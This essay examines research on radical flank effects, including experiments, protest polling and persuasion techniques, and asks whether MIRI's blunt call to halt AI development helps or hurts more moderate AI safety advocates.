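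Contrast with stricter proposals didn't help SB 1047 much. When Newsom vetoed it, MIRI was already calling for a worldwide halt, and the Center for AI Policy had published its much stricter bill. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes SB 1047 as having "a fairly light touch." Critics still called the bill's supporters doomers. But perhaps few people in Sacramento had heard of the stricter proposals, and nobody knows how the bill would have fared without them.

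### Radical demands and radical tactics

The most useful experiments for judging MIRI's influence separate what a group demands from how it behaves. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) asked Americans to read about two fictional groups in the same movement. They varied the first group's demands and tactics independently, and gave everyone the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

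In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about animal rights. The first activist group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. It either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about climate change. The first activist group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

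The table shows average support for the moderate group that everyone read about second.

| First group's tactics | First group's demand | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Peaceful | Radical | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the second. Both increases are about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Radical demands had no reliable effect on support. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

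MIRI resembles the group in the second row, which made a radical demand peacefully. Support for the moderates was slightly higher in that row than in the first, by 0.22 points out of 7 and 1.75 out of 100, but both differences could be due to chance. The experiments therefore don't show that a demand like MIRI's helps moderates, though a small benefit is possible, and they provide no evidence that it hurts them.

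In the animal rights experiment, the radical group itself got much less support when it wanted to end meat-eating (an average of 2.53 out of 7) than when it wanted better farms (4.46). If AI is similar, MIRI could be unpopular without making its moderate allies unpopular too.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, participants read about the groups one after the other, which made the contrast easy to notice, and no opponent told them the two were really the same. Second, neither radical group said everyone was going to die. The experiments varied what the groups wanted and did, whereas much of the objection to MIRI concerns what it predicts.

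Yudkowsky's notorious proposal to bomb rogue data centers may also count as an extreme tactic, not only a demand. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, includes "inflammatory rhetoric" among extreme tactics, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. In three experiments on protests, such tactics reduced support for the cause. Readers who hear about Yudkowsky's proposal may not distinguish between advocating force and using it.

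Researchers also disagree about whether moderates gain from radical tactics. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical flank raised support for moderates in a British experiment about university catering (485 participants). In an American experiment about fracking (455 participants), it only lowered support for the radicals.

The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit to a more moderate climate group from extreme protests. Researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax.

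Other studies found that protests damaged only people's opinion of the activists. Joly, a political scientist in Berlin, and his colleagues found that people disliked obstructive climate protests but didn't become significantly less supportive of the protesters' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two similar studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, which found no loss of support for the wider movement. These samples are much smaller than the French one, so the studies could easily have missed a modest loss.

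### What happened around real protests

The term "radical flank effect" comes from Haines's research on the American civil rights movement. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022), he found that donations to seven major organizations rose roughly five- to sevenfold around the time of radical actions such as the Freedom Rides of 1961. Moderate groups such as the NAACP received more of the new money than radical ones. But the radical actions may not have caused the increase, since donors may have been responding to events that affected the whole movement, and radicals sometimes escalate because moderates are already gaining ground.

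In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, and researchers used the campaign to test how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people beforehand and 1,415 of them again afterward (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023, *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of the moderate group (Ostarek et al., 2024).

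An increase of 2.6 points in two weeks would be worth having, but the study had no comparison group of people who missed the news. A United Nations climate summit also took place during those two weeks, and people who followed it could have heard more about both organizations. Ozden ran Social Change Lab at the time and thought that radical tactics often help, though he and Ostarek registered their hypothesis in advance.

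The public had expected the opposite. After three weeks of motorway blockades by another group in 2021, YouGov found that 73 percent of Britons thought such protests damaged perceptions of the climate movement, and only 5 percent thought they helped. People seem to overestimate how much an unpopular group harms its allies, perhaps because they assume others can't tell the groups apart. Moderates who worry that MIRI harms them could be making the same mistake.

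British politicians tried to blur the distinction between Labour and Just Stop Oil. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes how Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil." Both Labour and the activists wanted to end new oil and gas licenses. Between May and July 2023, public opinion swung from favoring such a ban to opposing it. Most of the shift came from Conservative voters, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly toward supporting it.

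That swing looks like both guilt by association and polarization, but Berglund and colleagues doubt that Just Stop Oil caused it. Of the 250 people they surveyed that July, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could state its demand reasonably accurately. The government's talk of energy independence from Russia is a more likely cause. The swing had reversed by February 2025, and Labour kept its policy once in office.

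Just Stop Oil had more success in drawing attention to its issue. The number of British articles mentioning oil or gas licenses rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of the group. In the months of heaviest coverage, however, the press focused on the activists and neglected their demand. MIRI has an advantage here because its demand is easy to state and its spokespeople are in the news mostly for making it.

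Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, reports preliminary results from a more controlled test of news coverage. Researchers collected every mainstream British article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years, then picked 100 at random, favoring those with more readers. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none:

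| Measure | Without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top national problem | 13% | +13 |
| Supports three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3 |
| Agrees with "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | −5 |

The changes are almost certainly in percentage points. If "13%" meant 13 percent of the original 13, the rise would be less than 2 points, too small to detect reliably in groups of this size. Salience therefore roughly doubled, at least for a few minutes. Vandeweerdt considers salience the easiest attitude to shift and thinks the policy and identity results matter more. Of twelve colleagues the researchers polled, six leaned toward the gain in policy support as more important, one leaned toward the loss of identity, and five couldn't say.

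The trial included no questions about moderate groups, so it shows only part of a flank effect. Still, people became more supportive of the policy while distancing themselves from the activists, which is roughly what a moderate group would hope for.

The effect of a radical flank may also depend on the audience. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. They used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous month, the odds of a more favorable comment on Fridays for Future rose 7 percent at left-leaning outlets and fell 5 percent at right-leaning ones.

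These effects didn't last. Over longer periods, comments at left-leaning outlets grew warmer toward Fridays for Future as either group got more coverage, but the increase per 100 articles was half as large for articles about Last Generation as for articles about Fridays for Future itself. People who comment on news articles are unusually engaged, so ordinary readers probably react less. Simpson and colleagues, by contrast, found that the flank effect didn't depend on party. Their participants read neutral descriptions, whereas German readers got the news from outlets with political leanings.

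The news outlet seems to matter. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Attitudes* (2024), a British study of the April 2019 Extinction Rebellion protests, found that a sample of BBC coverage increased support for activism, while a sample of Daily Mail coverage decreased it. If the same is true of AI, whether MIRI helps or hurts its allies will depend partly on editors it cannot control.

### Asking for a lot first, or a little

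Psychologists have studied a related question, whether one request changes the response to the next. In the "door-in-the-face" technique, a person makes a request so large that almost everyone refuses, then asks for the smaller thing they wanted. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused. When the researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for a day, 50 percent agreed, compared with 17 percent of students who heard only the second request.

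In an experiment by Cialdini's team, making a large request first made people more likely to agree to a smaller one only when the same person made both. Then 56 percent agreed, compared with 32 percent of those who heard only the small request and 11 percent of those who heard it from a second person. The groups had only about twenty people each. The likely explanation is that people feel they should answer a concession with one of their own, and a second person hasn't conceded anything. MIRI could use the technique itself, by asking for a halt and then for its off-switch, but it can't easily use it to help a moderate group win a reporting rule.

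Later research found much smaller effects than the zoo experiment. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Thomas Feeley, Ashley Anker and Ariel Aloe found an average correlation of about 0.13 between using the technique and getting people to say yes. If about half of people agree overall, that means roughly 56 percent say yes when the technique is used and 44 percent when it isn't. The effect on whether people did what they had promised was too small to distinguish from zero.

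Amodei's preference for passing small laws first resembles the opposite technique, "foot-in-the-door." In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their lawns. Only 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had already accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Different people made the two requests, so this technique, unlike door-in-the-face, can work across organizations. In principle, moderates could win a small law and a blunt group could then ask for a larger one. Early meta-analyses found an average correlation of between 0.1 and 0.2, again a far smaller effect than in the original experiment.

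Neither technique transfers easily to politics. The experimenters asked individuals for favors that nobody else opposed. A legislator answers to voters, donors and party leaders, and companies that lose the first vote will lobby harder before the second. Door-in-the-face also works best when the second request follows immediately, but bills can be a year apart, with an election in between. A legislator who has voted to require incident reports might see themselves as someone who regulates AI and want to do more. They might equally feel they have dealt with AI, a feeling Soares thinks mild bills encourage.

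### Flanks within the AI movement

No published study appears to have measured whether hearing from a blunt AI group changes support for a moderate one. The closest evidence comes from incidents, most of which involve groups with more radical tactics than MIRI's.

Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes Stop AI, founded in 2024 and best known for civil disobedience, as the most radical of the protest groups. OpenAI once locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that the authorities attributed to an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, both Stop AI and PauseAI issued statements condemning violence. PauseAI evidently thought it needed to do this even though it had no reported part in the threat.

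PauseAI had a more direct problem in 2026. Transformer reported that the suspect in an attack that AI safety groups condemned had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI again condemned the violence, but anyone can join such a server, and no group can vet everyone who agrees with it.

Similar names make it even harder for groups to keep their reputations separate. PauseAI and PauseAI US have different leaders and approaches, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argued that the public will credit or blame each for what the other does, despite any disclaimers.

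Maxime Fournes of PauseAI says that people like Bengio deliberately keep their distance from the group to preserve a middle-ground position, which reduces its visible support. If he is right about their motives, Bengio's approach fits the research by Simpson and colleagues, who expect moderates to gain more when they separate themselves from radicals. Bengio hasn't had to hide his fear of extinction to keep that distance, since he signed the 2023 statement.

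If the contrast comes from tactics, MIRI is among the groups most likely to benefit from Stop AI's civil disobedience, because its own methods look conventional beside a blockade. But few groups in the movement use such tactics. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) notes the gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures.

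Even the protests can be hard to tell apart from the moderate wing. In November 2026, campaigners gathered at Anthropic's stock market debut to demand a ban on AI that can build more capable AI. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) criticized them as far too friendly to the company. Some signs had insider jokes, and another was a reminder of Anthropic's promise not to push the frontier. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only self-improving AI. Tadepalli feared that reporters would see a "family squabble." Because such a protest hardly looks like opposition, it is unlikely to make Anthropic's allies look moderate by comparison.

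### When the moderates privately agree

A division of labor between blunt and moderate voices is easiest to defend when the two groups disagree. A researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent can ask for incident reports while MIRI asks for a halt, and both are saying what they believe. The arrangement is more fragile if the researcher puts the risk at 80 percent and is being moderate for strategic reasons, because legislators then think they are choosing between two opinions when both groups hold the same one.

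MIRI has already weakened any such plan. When it set out to fill what it called a void at the "candid end" of the debate, it announced that many people at pragmatic organizations privately agreed with it. An opponent of a modest bill can quote this to argue that the bill's supporters want a shutdown, even if they are sincere moderates.

Suppose a moderate group gains 4 points of support by seeming more reasonable than MIRI, but would lose 20 if people learned that its staff secretly wanted the same thing. Concealment would then increase support on average only if the chance of exposure were below one in six (4 / (4 + 20)). These numbers are invented, but 4 points is about what radical tactics achieved in the climate experiment. Exposure seems quite likely, because people in the field have published their views for years, and one resignation, leaked email or old forum post could be enough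 to reveal what the staff want.

If blunt voices succeed, they could also become less useful to moderates. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on radical groups in several movements, argues that weak radical groups tend to help a movement's center, while strong ones damage its credibility and deny it "plausible deniability." A small, eccentric MIRI would be easy for moderates to disown. After Hubinger's warning in September 2026, moderates could no longer present extinction as a fringe concern.

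The incentives to be blunt are also unstable. Each advocate would prefer that someone else take the ridicule and lose the invitations, so a movement that relies on volunteers to be blunt may get too few. If bluntness starts to attract donations and millions of views, the movement may get too many, leaving few people willing to do the dull work of amending a bill.

Moderates who agree with MIRI could keep the division of labor without the secrecy by telling legislators that they would welcome a halt but are there to discuss a reporting rule that can pass now. Opponents would then have no hidden goal to expose. The moderates' tactics would still differ from those of more radical groups, and any contrast the experiments found came from tactics. But the moderates would be admitting to a radical goal, and groups with radical goals were much less popular in the animal rights experiment.
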